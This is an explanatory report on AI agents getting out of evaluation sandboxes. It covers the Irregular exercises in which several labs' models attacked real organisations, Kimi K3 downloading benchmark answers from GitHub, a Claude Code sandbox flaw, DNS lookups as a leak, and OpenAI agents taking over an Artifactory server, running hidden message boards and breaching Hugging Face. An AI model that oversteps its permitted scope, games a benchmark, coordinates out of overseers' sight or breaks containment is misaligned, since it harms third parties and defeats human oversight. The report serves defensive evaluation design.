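| Claude Mythos 5 | A document named a package that nobody had registered | Credentials found in the exercise | Trying to load an outside page with those credentials |
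| Anthropic's internal research model | A timer shut the target down | Through the target machines | Trying to load an outside page from the target machines |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The model made its target unreachable and could not end the run | The same as the internal research model's | The same test from the target machines |
| OpenAI's model | The target's name matched a real domain | Unpublished | Looking up the name before the run |
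| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Trying to load an outside page from every machine in the exercise |
| Google's Gemini | Unpublished | Unpublished | The same test as for Muse Spark 1.1 |

The most obvious test, loading an outside page from the agent's own machine, would have exposed the connection that Opus 4.7 used. It could have missed the other three routes at Anthropic, because those agents reached the internet with credentials they had found or through the machines they were working on. An agent in an attack exercise is told to take over other machines, so a tester has to try the connection from each machine that the agent might control by the end. Anthropic similarly wrote that careful validation of "all internet access paths" before the tests would have helped.

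Removing a trigger is less dependable than closing the connection. If Irregular had chosen a different company name, Opus 4.7 would probably have left that victim alone, but the connection would have stayed open for the next model with a reason to use it. Triggers are also hard to list in advance. Few designers would foresee an agent disabling its own target. Some triggers are easier to catch, such as a timer that stops the target after 24 hours in a test that can run for 34, or an exit command that fails when someone tries it.

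Anthropic later replayed part of the internal research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. These replays started from an edited transcript and covered only one model, so they do not prove that a working way to end the task would have prevented the intrusion. But the instruction is easy to add, and an agent that cannot end an impossible task has a reason to keep searching.

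Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had explained which systems were in and out of scope. That may be too optimistic, because agents in AISI's tests acted outside the permitted networks even though the prompt named those networks. Anthropic said only that a truthful statement about the connection might have changed how the model treated the real systems it encountered, and someone would have had to discover the connection before writing one.

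### What the companies say went wrong

The companies agree that the connection should have been closed and that no agent needed an unknown software flaw to use it, but they describe the cause differently. In July, Anthropic cited both a "misunderstanding" with its partner and a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. By August 31, it mentioned only a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment. OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration of the testing environment. Meta's spokesperson called it "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026).

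If the cause was a misunderstanding, Irregular might have offered a connected environment while Anthropic believed it had ordered a closed one. If it was a simple misconfiguration, both companies wanted the environment closed and somebody at Irregular failed to close it. Irregular's August post is consistent with either explanation. In it, Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also defends controlled access as sometimes critical to a realistic test and promises to agree more clearly with customers on how each exercise is set up.

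The latest account points to a simple misconfiguration. According to EconoTimes, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg on November 3 that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests. He mentioned time pressure and said the company had fixed the problem the same day. The time pressure is plausible, since there were only two or three days for thousands of simulations. But the fix took less than a day, which suggests that checking the controls beforehand would have been a small burden compared with the damage.

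In a statement quoted by Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The statement fairly describes the boundary, since the agents used connections that the environment allowed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape". However, the statement is a poor defence of the tester, because even a well-built boundary can have an unknown flaw, but here nobody had switched the boundary on. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures".

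Irregular's claim that everything came from "a single evaluation scenario" is harder to accept. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the January incident arose in another exercise. A matching company name cannot explain the malicious package or the targets that stopped responding. The common element must be the network settings of an environment that several exercises shared. Irregular's post concentrates on the matching name, the most forgivable part of the story. Woodward observed in The Record that a shared cause does not turn several intrusions into one incident.

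The company also said that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first review found an even lower rate of six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Neither figure measures how often an agent with an open connection and an unreachable target attacked somebody, because nobody has published how many runs met those conditions. The low rate helps explain why the fault lasted. Nearly every run gave a normal result, and the logs of an attack exercise are full of activity that would look alarming anywhere else. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved the problem of monitoring such logs before selling its tests.

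Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own, and acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In September it withdrew part of its first explanation after concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred in a properly isolated environment. An unnamed source told Semafor that Irregular no longer gives models under test any connection to the internet and intends to keep them offline until a new containment process is ready.

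### What remains unpublished

No company has publicly named the setting at fault or said who last changed it. It could have been a firewall rule, a default in a cloud service or a step missing from a script. Lahav said the controls were not configured, which narrows the possibilities a little but does not explain why agents found at least three different routes out. Other testers would therefore not know where to look for the same mistake.

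The number of victims is also uncertain. Anthropic's reports describe four organisations whose systems its models entered, Google has confirmed three, and OpenAI and Meta have described one each. These add up to nine, but the true total may be lower because models from different developers may have attacked the same company. It may also be higher if other clients of Irregular were affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined to say whether any were when asked on August 7, about a week after it had told Google about the problem. Irregular's post a week later still gave no total.

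None of the developers has named the organisations its models entered. Two of the first three organisations in Anthropic's account had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published the account. Anthropic has released a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run and says it is withholding the others to protect the affected organisations. It has also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to its transcripts and staff to investigate all four incidents. Much less is public about the other developers' cases. Google and Meta have not published the prompts their models received, so it is unclear whether those also contained a false claim that the environment was isolated.

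Irregular promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, including when a model should have internet access. By early November it had not announced a publication date.

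## Allowlists and default settings that permit too much

Nobody had configured the isolation controls for Irregular's tests. A sandbox can also leak when its operators have configured the controls and most traffic is blocked, because the rules permit more than their author realised. An allowlist may include a site that hosts far more than the agent needs. Leaving a setting empty may switch off a restriction. A supporting service, such as domain name lookup, may stay open in a sandbox labelled as having no network.

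### Kimi K3 and the answers on GitHub

In early August 2026, the US start-up Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had downloaded the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark while being tested on it. Frontier had expected the sandbox to prevent outside access, according to Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026).

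According to Frontier's report, quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), Kimi K3 examined its network and found that the sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It then downloaded a complete copy of the benchmark's official repository and read the solution from its own disk. It used ordinary commands throughout. The allowlist was meant for package maintenance, and it also permitted PyPI and the servers that supply software for Debian, a version of Linux.

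GitHub is often on allowlists because developers distribute many tools there. For example, the sandbox tool described in Docs.rs' *sboxd 0.1.7* includes GitHub in its built-in tables of well-known package sites. But GitHub also hosts benchmarks, often with their solutions. A rule based on domain names cannot separate the tools from the solutions because both come from github.com, so an agent allowed to install software from GitHub can also download the solutions.

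Among the first reports, The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) said that a misconfiguration had left the sandbox's outbound internet access open. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Frontier clarified the next day that access had been limited to the allowlist. Because a sandbox with an allowlist already blocks other network access by default, Frontier's recommendation to block access by default would not alone have kept K3 off GitHub. Its other recommendation, to permit as few connections as possible, would have helped if somebody had applied it to the allowlist's GitHub entry.

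Accounts also differ on whose sandbox it was. Frontier ran the test using Inspect, open-source software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Star's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026) described the sandbox as "from the UK government's AI Security Institute", and The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say* said the institute had developed the testing environment. Readers could wrongly conclude from either article that AISI ran the test.

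Frontier and AISI disagree about who was responsible for the settings. Frontier says that it used Inspect's default sandbox without changing it and did not intentionally turn on internet access, according to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. An AISI spokesperson called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users must configure Inspect for their own needs, with the help of AISI's published guidance.

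*Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Inspect runs an agent's commands without a sandbox unless the user chooses one, and that the settings it generates for a Docker container restrict internet access. If that is right, neither default matches the sandbox K3 found, which blocked most sites and permitted a few. Somebody must have written that allowlist, perhaps Frontier or perhaps the benchmark's authors, since a benchmark can come with its own container settings. If the benchmark's authors wrote it, Frontier could truthfully say that it had changed nothing, and AISI that its software had not opened the connection.

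AISI built the framework, and Frontier assembled and started the sandbox, but it remains unclear who put GitHub on the allowlist. Still, of the two, only Frontier could have tested this sandbox before the run. "We used the default" is also weak evidence of isolation, because it indicates only that the speaker made no changes, not what the default permits.

Wang Tiezhen, formerly of the AI company Hugging Face, told 每日经济新闻 that K3 had only fetched information through a connection that was already open and had not broken into anybody's system. ComplexDiscovery classes the case as a failure of benchmark integrity and egress control rather than an escape. This seems fair, although the same opening could have allowed more harm in another test. GitHub accepts uploads as well as downloads, so an agent with a GitHub credential and confidential files in its sandbox could have published those files.

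The immediate effect was to distort the benchmark score, which was supposed to measure security skill but instead reflected a network rule that let the model look up the solutions. Frontier warned that other capable models with the same access are probably finding the same shortcut. That inference is reasonable but unconfirmed, and evaluators could check it by searching their transcripts for downloads of the benchmark. In July, AISI and its US counterpart had published K3's score on a different test, ExploitBench, as 32.2%, against 76.2% for a leading US model. That gap is evidence about ability only if neither model could look up the solutions.

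Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, said K3's use of the opening suggested that it lacked the internal guardrails of other models. To support that comparison, Frontier would need to give other models the same task in the same sandbox. Matt Fredrikson, head of the AI security company Gray Swan, was not surprised by K3's behaviour. He said a model with a goal and no clearly stated limits may find its own way to the answer.

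Moonshot declined to comment to 每日经济新闻, but it had warned in its technical report on K3, published on July 27, that more capable agents explore their environments more aggressively and may try to earn a reward by cheating. In Moonshot's early experiments with ordinary containers, agents had accidentally crashed or frozen the kernel several times. The company therefore moved its training sandboxes to small virtual machines based on Firecracker, which let agents mount disks and start virtual machines of their own. With the same allowlist, however, K3 could have downloaded the same answers from inside one of these machines.

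Agents may also use the network when their task gives them no reason to. *Let It Flow*, Alibaba's report on its ROME model, describes a training sandbox that made outbound connections nobody had requested. An operator who bases an allowlist on what a task seems to need will not predict every connection an agent tries, so the operator has to consider everything each entry permits.

### An empty list that allowed everything

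With GitHub, the software enforced the rule as written, but an allowlist can also fail because the software interprets a blank setting in an unexpected way. A control "fails closed" if it blocks everything when a setting is missing or something breaks, and "fails open" if it lets everything through. Some products fail open by design. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, a container can normally send traffic anywhere until somebody applies a network rule that covers it.

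Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the tool behind Claude Code's built-in sandbox, enforces its allowlist with a proxy on the user's computer. Early versions accidentally allowed unrestricted network access when the list was empty, although the tool's documentation said an empty list blocked all access.

The program counted the domains on the allowlist to decide whether to start the proxy, which was needed only to let permitted traffic through. It mistakenly used the same result to decide whether to restrict the network at all. With an empty list, the program correctly didn't start the proxy, but it also didn't restrict the network, so the sandboxed code kept its ordinary connection.

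| Domains on the allowlist | What the operator expected | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Access to those three | Started the proxy and blocked everything else |
| One | Access to that one | Started the proxy and blocked everything else |
| None | No access | Applied no network restriction |

Removing an entry from an allowlist should never make anything new reachable. Here, removing the last entry made everything reachable, so the flaw affected the operators who had asked for the strictest setting. It was also easy to miss in testing, because a developer who allowed one site and confirmed that the sandbox blocked all others would have had little reason to expect an empty list to be less safe.

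The operator's setting was correct, so this was a flaw in the software and not a misconfiguration. As with a misconfiguration, though, the agent could have fetched a web page with an ordinary request, without discovering the flaw. A single request from inside the sandbox would therefore have revealed the problem.

A user named bendrucker reported the flaw, which security databases list as CVE-2025-66479. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the update to November 26, 2025, and CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), a copy of the public advisory, dates from December 4. For those eight days, users could install the fix but had no advisory explaining it. The delay matters because the update protects only future runs. Operators who had relied on an empty list also needed to know that their earlier runs had been open,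 so they could check what had happened.

The advisory rates the severity as low, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the entry in a Spanish government database, scores it 1.8 out of 10. A general score cannot reflect how a particular operator uses the tool. An open connection may do no harm if a programmer is running a trusted script in the sandbox. But if a tester relies on the empty list to keep an attacking agent off the internet, the flaw removes the entire network boundary, and the low score is a poor reason to postpone the update.

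SecurityWeek reports that there was a second way around Claude Code's network sandbox. Aonan Guan, the researcher who found it, said an attacker could have stolen data by combining it with a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads. He also said Anthropic had patched it silently.

### Name lookups in a sandbox with no network

A sandbox can block every web connection and still exchange information with the outside through the domain name system (DNS). Computers find each other by numerical address, so a program must look up the address of example.com before contacting it. The program sends its query to a server called a resolver, usually nearby. If the resolver does not have the address, it queries other servers, ending with one run by or for the domain's owner.

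The owner's server therefore receives the name being looked up and determines the reply. This lets information leave the sandbox and return even if a firewall blocks every direct connection between the sandbox and that server. In the diagram used earlier to define isolation, one arrow runs from the sandbox to the resolver and another from the resolver to the outside. A single lookup carries very little data, so moving a large file this way is slow, but a password or an access key is only a few dozen characters long.

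Operators can easily overlook DNS lookups as a route out of the sandbox. The firewall shows traffic to an internal resolver, which looks harmless, and blocking lookups makes many programs fail in confusing ways. A lookup also feels like preparation for a connection rather than a connection itself. An engineer who tries several web pages from the sandbox and fails to load any of them may honestly report that it has no network access.

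Security research in 2026 showed that code running in the "sandbox" mode of Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a cloud service that runs code for AI agents, could still look up external domain names. Amazon Web Services told the researcher that it would change its documentation's description of sandbox mode rather than make a fix, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, which quotes the reply.

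The reply is partly defensible. If AWS considers lookups a necessary part of the service, correcting the description helps, because customers who read it can add a barrier of their own or choose another mode. But customers who relied on the old description still have sandboxes as open as before, and they will learn this only if they reread a page they had no reason to revisit. By agreeing to change the description, AWS in effect accepted that the old one could mislead.

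Anthropic and AWS each had a product that did not match its documentation. Anthropic's documentation said that an empty allowlist meant no access, and the company changed the program to make this true. AWS left its program unchanged and undertook to change the documentation instead, which can make the isolation claim accurate but leaves the connection open.

Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* argues that a sandbox's boundary includes DNS, proxies, internal networks and "every intentionally permitted destination". Vercel, which sells services to developers, has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point follows from how DNS lookups work.

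Many sandboxes don't need a resolver. If all traffic goes through a proxy, a program can give the proxy a site's name, and the proxy can check the name against the allowlist before looking up the address. The proxy can then block a request for a forbidden name without sending a lookup to any outside server. This is another advantage of the single-channel design in Anthropic's deployment guide. If programs in the sandbox must do their own lookups, the operator can use a resolver that handles only names on the allowlist.

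### A worked allowlist

Suppose a team wants an agent to fix bugs in a Python program. The agent must copy the program's code, install packages, contact the model that directs it and save its results. The team writes one allowlist entry for each need and adds a public DNS resolver so that the agent can look up domain names. An asterisk in an entry stands for any subdomain.

| Entry | What it was meant for | What it also permits | A narrower arrangement |
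|---|---|---|---|
| github.com | Copying one repository | Reading every public repository, including benchmark answers, and uploading with any account the agent can use | Copy the repository into the sandbox before the run |
| *.pypi.org | Installing Python packages | Installing anything that anybody has published there, opening an account and publishing new packages | An internal mirror that holds only approved packages |
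| The model provider's API | Sending the agent's requests to the model | Using the provider's other functions, such as file storage, under any account whose key the agent has | A proxy that adds the team's own key and refuses other functions |
| *.amazonaws.com | Saving results to the team's cloud storage | Exchanging data with storage and machines that other Amazon customers rent | Have the harness collect the results from outside |
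| A public resolver | Turning names into addresses | Exchanging small amounts of data with the owner of any domain | Let the proxy do the lookups |

The third column shows that the entries differ greatly in how much they expose. A colleague who checked only the reasons for each entry would miss this and approve the whole list, because every reason is good. The Amazon entry is by far the widest, since anyone can rent a machine there and use it for anything. In practice, allowing it comes close to allowing the whole internet, but a team that thinks of it as "our storage" may consider it safer than GitHub.

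A wildcard intended for downloads, like the one in the PyPI entry, also permits publishing, because PyPI receives new packages at one of its subdomains. Claude Mythos 5 used the publishing function to put a malicious package on the registry. The documentation for sboxd suggests the same pattern, *.pypi.org, for Python tools. The sandbox limits the effect by replacing wildcards for well-known package sites with a list of known subdomains, but the agent can still install any package on the registry.

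The team could also limit when each entry applies. Tensorlake's *Your Sandbox Shouldn't Keep Its Install-Time Network Access* points out that a sandbox that needed PyPI during setup can often still reach it when model-written code starts to run. Tensorlake, which sells sandboxes, proposes a separate network policy for each stage of a job, from installation to delivery, with the sandbox fully sealed at the end. If Frontier's sandbox needed GitHub only for setup, blocking GitHub before the test began would have kept K3 from the answers. Tensorlake acknowledges that changing the policy does not close connections that are already open or remove files that the agent has already downloaded.

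Staged access does not help if the agent has to choose its own packages during the job, but a narrower rule can. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, found that the container in which OpenAI's ChatGPT runs code blocks general outbound requests but lets package managers fetch software through curated internal proxies. It also has a separate mechanism for downloading from selected public addresses.

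With all the narrower arrangements in place, the team's sandbox can contact only two services, the package mirror and the proxy that leads to the model. The team has removed access to GitHub, Amazon and the resolver without giving up any part of the job. Both remaining services still have outside connections of their own, and the agent in OpenAI's July incident got out through a vulnerability in this kind of allowlisted package proxy (GitLab, 2026).

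## Indirect paths through shared internal services

OpenAI intended its sandboxes to have no route to the internet or to one another except through controlled services. One of these services was OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Between May and July 2026, agents used the server to exchange messages, reach the internet and attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

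### One server for every sandbox

On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through the Artifactory server, where only the server's own software limited what the agent could fetch.

Many runs also logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so the server treated them as one user. It could not keep one run's files private from another, and OpenAI could not revoke one run's access without affecting the rest. A shared login also makes it harder for staff to tell which model did what on the network. OpenAI lists this problem, poor attribution, among the risks that its network controls were meant to address.

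The shared credential let agents store files on the server as well as read them. Limiting agents to reading, which is all that installing a package requires, would not have stopped them from exchanging messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents could do so with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Artifactory keeps a record of what its users fetch, and other users can see it, so an agent that could only request packages could still leave a trace for others to read.

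Files on the server also outlasted the containers, so an agent starting in June could find what another had written in May. On June 11, OpenAI began training a new, more persistent model, which had access to messages left by earlier models, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

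### From a note to administrator access

Agents wrote their first known file to the server on April 20. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but the attempt stored a file there. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. The credential OpenAI had given the agents let them do this without exploiting a software flaw.

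On May 26, agents reached the internet through Artifactory for the first time. They used a flaw that let them direct the server to outside addresses, and relied partly on information from the notes.

That evening, other agents reached the internet through OpenAI's web cache. They found six Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online, used them to create a repository on the site, and set up a small relay there that could fetch other pages for them. The cache was meant for reading web content, but it had passed on requests that made changes on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack.

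A month later, agents took over the server itself. On June 26 they combined the shared credential with a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed logins, and obtained administrator rights. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts of their own. They then installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server, so they controlled the program that was supposed to limit their access. Staff discovered the activity the next day through a monitoring alert but let the evaluation continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it stopped responding.

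### The rebuild of July 5 and 6

OpenAI took the compromised server offline on July 5 and had a rebuilt one running at 01:16 UTC on July 6. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions that agents had exploited, and restricted the kinds of request they could make. It also reported the login flaw to JFrog. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on the afternoon of July 6, which is some evidence that the repairs worked.

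OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, when the rebuilt server had been running for less than 47 hours, agents loaded a public bug-tracking page on the internet.

The agents had found a separate flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. The rebuild had blocked particular ways of using the route through the server, but the sandboxes could still contact the server and the server could still contact the internet. OpenAI would have needed to know every flaw in a large, complicated program to be sure no other way out existed.

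The first repair could establish little, as the number of flaws found later shows. On July 6, OpenAI reported one vulnerability to JFrog. The Artifactory release that fixed OpenAI's findings was eventually linked to eight entries in the public register of software flaws, according to ToolsLib (2026), citing the news site BleepingComputer. The results of the three failed attempts on July 6 were accurate, but they covered only the requests tried.

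Removing the shared credential had a similarly limited effect. By the afternoon of July 8, agents had built a new message board, this time by putting their messages in the names of folders on the server. According to Willison, they used a part of Artifactory that required no login. Before the rebuild, the server had treated many runs as the same user, and now it accepted messages from them without identifying them. To separate the runs, OpenAI would have had to give each one its own identity and make the server keep their activity apart.

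The new board became much larger than the first. Wijk and colleagues (two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended all the agents to work in isolation from one another. The researchers used the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, all supplied by OpenAI. They had AI agents do much of the reading, so their counts are better treated as estimates.

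JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes the repair more favourably. It states that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event, but does not identify that event. If JFrog means the outage of July 4, agents got out of the fully patched system on July 8. If it means something later in July, the claim leaves out two months of earlier activity. In either case, "fully patched" can only mean that the operator has installed every available fix, which does not cover flaws that nobody has reported.

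Another Artifactory flaw emerged in late August. JFrog rated it critical because it could give an attacker administrator access. *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) lists the July release that fixed OpenAI's findings among the affected versions, and notes reports that attackers were already using the new flaw. Nothing published connects it to OpenAI's agents. But a customer who had updated promptly in July, and relied on that update to keep agents off the internet, would have been exposed again within weeks.

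### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

At first, the agents' new access seems to have let them load web pages but not send data or fill in forms. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by researchers from several organisations, describes how the agents got round this limit by combining ordinary web services, including a link shortener. Permission to read the web may therefore let an agent do more than read, because some websites carry out an action when a particular address is loaded.

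On July 9, agents took over an unprotected application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. Modal's own platform was not compromised. The next day, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where agents in other runs could use them.

The attack reached Hugging Face's internal systems on July 11. An agent uploaded a specially prepared dataset, and the Hugging Face server that processed it disclosed credentials for the company's production environment. Those credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one container to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines that run containers together). Hugging Face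 cut off their access on July 13.

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that the software it distributes was clean. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials.

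On July 27 Hugging Face followed this with *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which reconstructs the intrusion from about 17,600 recovered actions. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five datasets of customer content. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, or with CyberGym, a related set of challenges. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about search queries.

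*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the figure of five is easy to misread, because it covers only the customer content the agents reached. OpenAI reports that the agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. In one private repository, an agent submitted a change to the source code, but nobody merged it into the product.

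*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used an option that only simulates the result. The agents already had extensive access by then and could have done more damage, so this restraint came from their own behaviour, not from a barrier around them.

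Some of the stolen data stayed exposed after the intrusion ended. In September, the Swarm traces researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that agents had hidden in public shortened links. The pieces included Hugging Face access keys and other sensitive information, and the links had been available for over two months. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July and already knew of the material, but not of this set of links. Revoking a key makes published copies of it useless but does not protect other published information, such as the details of an internal network that Hugging Face asked the researchers to remove from their dataset.

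OpenAI said in a July 28 update that its models had also accessed four accounts across four publicly available services, but that it had found nothing else as severe as the compromise of Hugging Face.

### A second takeover at OpenAI

While some agents were inside Hugging Face, others attacked Artifactory again. On July 13 they used another unknown flaw to run code on the rebuilt server and steal the key it used to sign administrator logins. With this key, they could create valid logins whenever they needed them.

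Six days later, a different OpenAI model in a separate evaluation found copies of this kind of key material in the server's storage, where earlier agents had left them in an area readable without logging in. The model used them to regain administrator access. Agents then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud, read 956 stored secrets, and created public entry points that may have exposed some internal research systems to the internet. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

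The shared storage explains this second takeover better than a poor clean-up after the first, because it allowed one run to leave a working key where a later run could pick it up. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, attributes the takeover to the clean-up, but the dates suggest otherwise. OpenAI places the theft of the signing key on July 13, a week after the rebuild, and its staff could hardly have cleaned up after the new compromise before they discovered it on July 19.

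### Unknown flaws and human choices

Irregular's tests and the Kimi K3 case involved connections that agents could use without exploiting any software flaw. Misconfiguration alone does not seem to explain the OpenAI incident, though Horatau, a security engineer, comes close to saying it does. He describes the incident as bad design and a "classic" failure to separate systems, and argues that OpenAI put models trained to find vulnerabilities in an insecure environment and was then surprised when they found some. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the lessons are old and only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new.

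The table sorts the main causes by kind and shows how much each contributed to the agents' route to the internet.

| Cause | Kind | Part in the route to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| The sandboxes could contact the server, and the server could contact the internet | Design choice | Necessary for every route through the server |
| Flaws let agents direct the server to outside addresses | Unknown software flaws | Necessary for the routes in May and July |
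| Many runs used one credential | Design choice | Helped agents to organise in May and to gain administrator access in June |
| Runs could see what others left on the server | Design choice, using a product that does not separate its users | Spread techniques and credentials between runs |
| The web cache passed on requests that changed outside sites | Permitted access with too few limits | A separate route in May |
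| A machine had a publicly known flaw, and some internal accounts had too many rights | Late update and misconfiguration | None, but they made the damage inside OpenAI worse on July 19 |

The first two rows show why the claim is only partly true. The escape in July required both a human choice to connect the server to the internet and a flaw that was unknown at the time. If Artifactory had worked as JFrog intended, its internet connection would have given agents only packages, at least by any known route. If the server had had no internet access, the flaws would have let agents into the server but not onto the internet.

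These flaws are well documented. JFrog confirmed them, released fixes, and asked its customers to update, which a developer would not normally do for a mistake in one customer's settings. However, OpenAI and JFrog each have an interest in stressing how new the flaws were. An unknown flaw makes OpenAI look less careless, and JFrog presents the episode as proof that it repairs its products quickly.

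"Misconfiguration" is also an inaccurate name for several of the human causes. OpenAI intended many runs to share a credential and the server to fetch from outside, so a reviewer comparing the settings with the design would have found that they matched. The fault was in the design, which relied on a single program to separate agents from the internet, even though some of those agents were being tested on their ability to break into programs.

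OpenAI may have misconfigured one setting, anonymous access, which lets people use the server without logging in. According to JFrog's release notes, as reported by ToolsLib, the flaws could be combined into a critical attack if the operator had enabled this setting. It is off by default, and JFrog advises against enabling it on production systems. OpenAI has not said whether it had enabled the setting, but its report describes storage that could be read anonymously and access tokens issued to anonymous users, which would fit. If the setting was on, part of the apparent failure of JFrog's software was due to a setting that OpenAI could have changed.

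Horatau's criticism is strongest for the period after the rebuild. In May, OpenAI could reasonably say that it had not expected agents to break into a package server. By July 6, its staff knew that agents had gained administrator control of that server, even if the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. OpenAI could have foreseen that a complicated program with several known weaknesses would have more, though nobody could have predicted the particular flaw agents used on July 8. It resumed the evaluations with both of the server's connections still in place.

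### OpenAI's new network

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began changing the network around all its research containers. It required every workload to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all workloads outbound access. It also blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed that server from the container environment.

Removing the Artifactory server would most clearly have prevented the July escape. The virtual machines would have made less difference, because the agent that got out on July 9 used a server that OpenAI allowed it to contact. They also would not have protected the machine that ran Artifactory, where agents exploited a known operating system flaw on July 19 after getting inside the server. OpenAI therefore also plans to isolate, restrict or replace the remaining supporting services.

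The new design has two separate layers of network control for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster's infrastructure. Their value depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a wrong setting leaves each layer open on one day in a hundred. If the mistakes are unrelated, both layers will be open together on one day in 10,000. But if engineers copy the same faulty rule into both, the second layer adds nothing. Two layers also give no protection against a flaw in a service that both deliberately allow, as was the case with Artifactory.

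OpenAI has tried to address this by barring high-risk workloads from any "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive access means a route through another system. Technical controls are supposed to enforce the rule and prevent a compromised workload or service from changing its own network boundary. This is a better isolation claim than "no direct internet access" but harder to verify. OpenAI plans to check it with regular automated attacks on its own environment.

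OpenAI's report does not name a replacement for the package server, though some agents will still need software. They could get it from a collection of approved packages with no outside connection, but that collection would lack any package nobody had anticipated. This seems a minor limitation for an attack test with known tasks, since the designers can work out in advance which tools the agents need.

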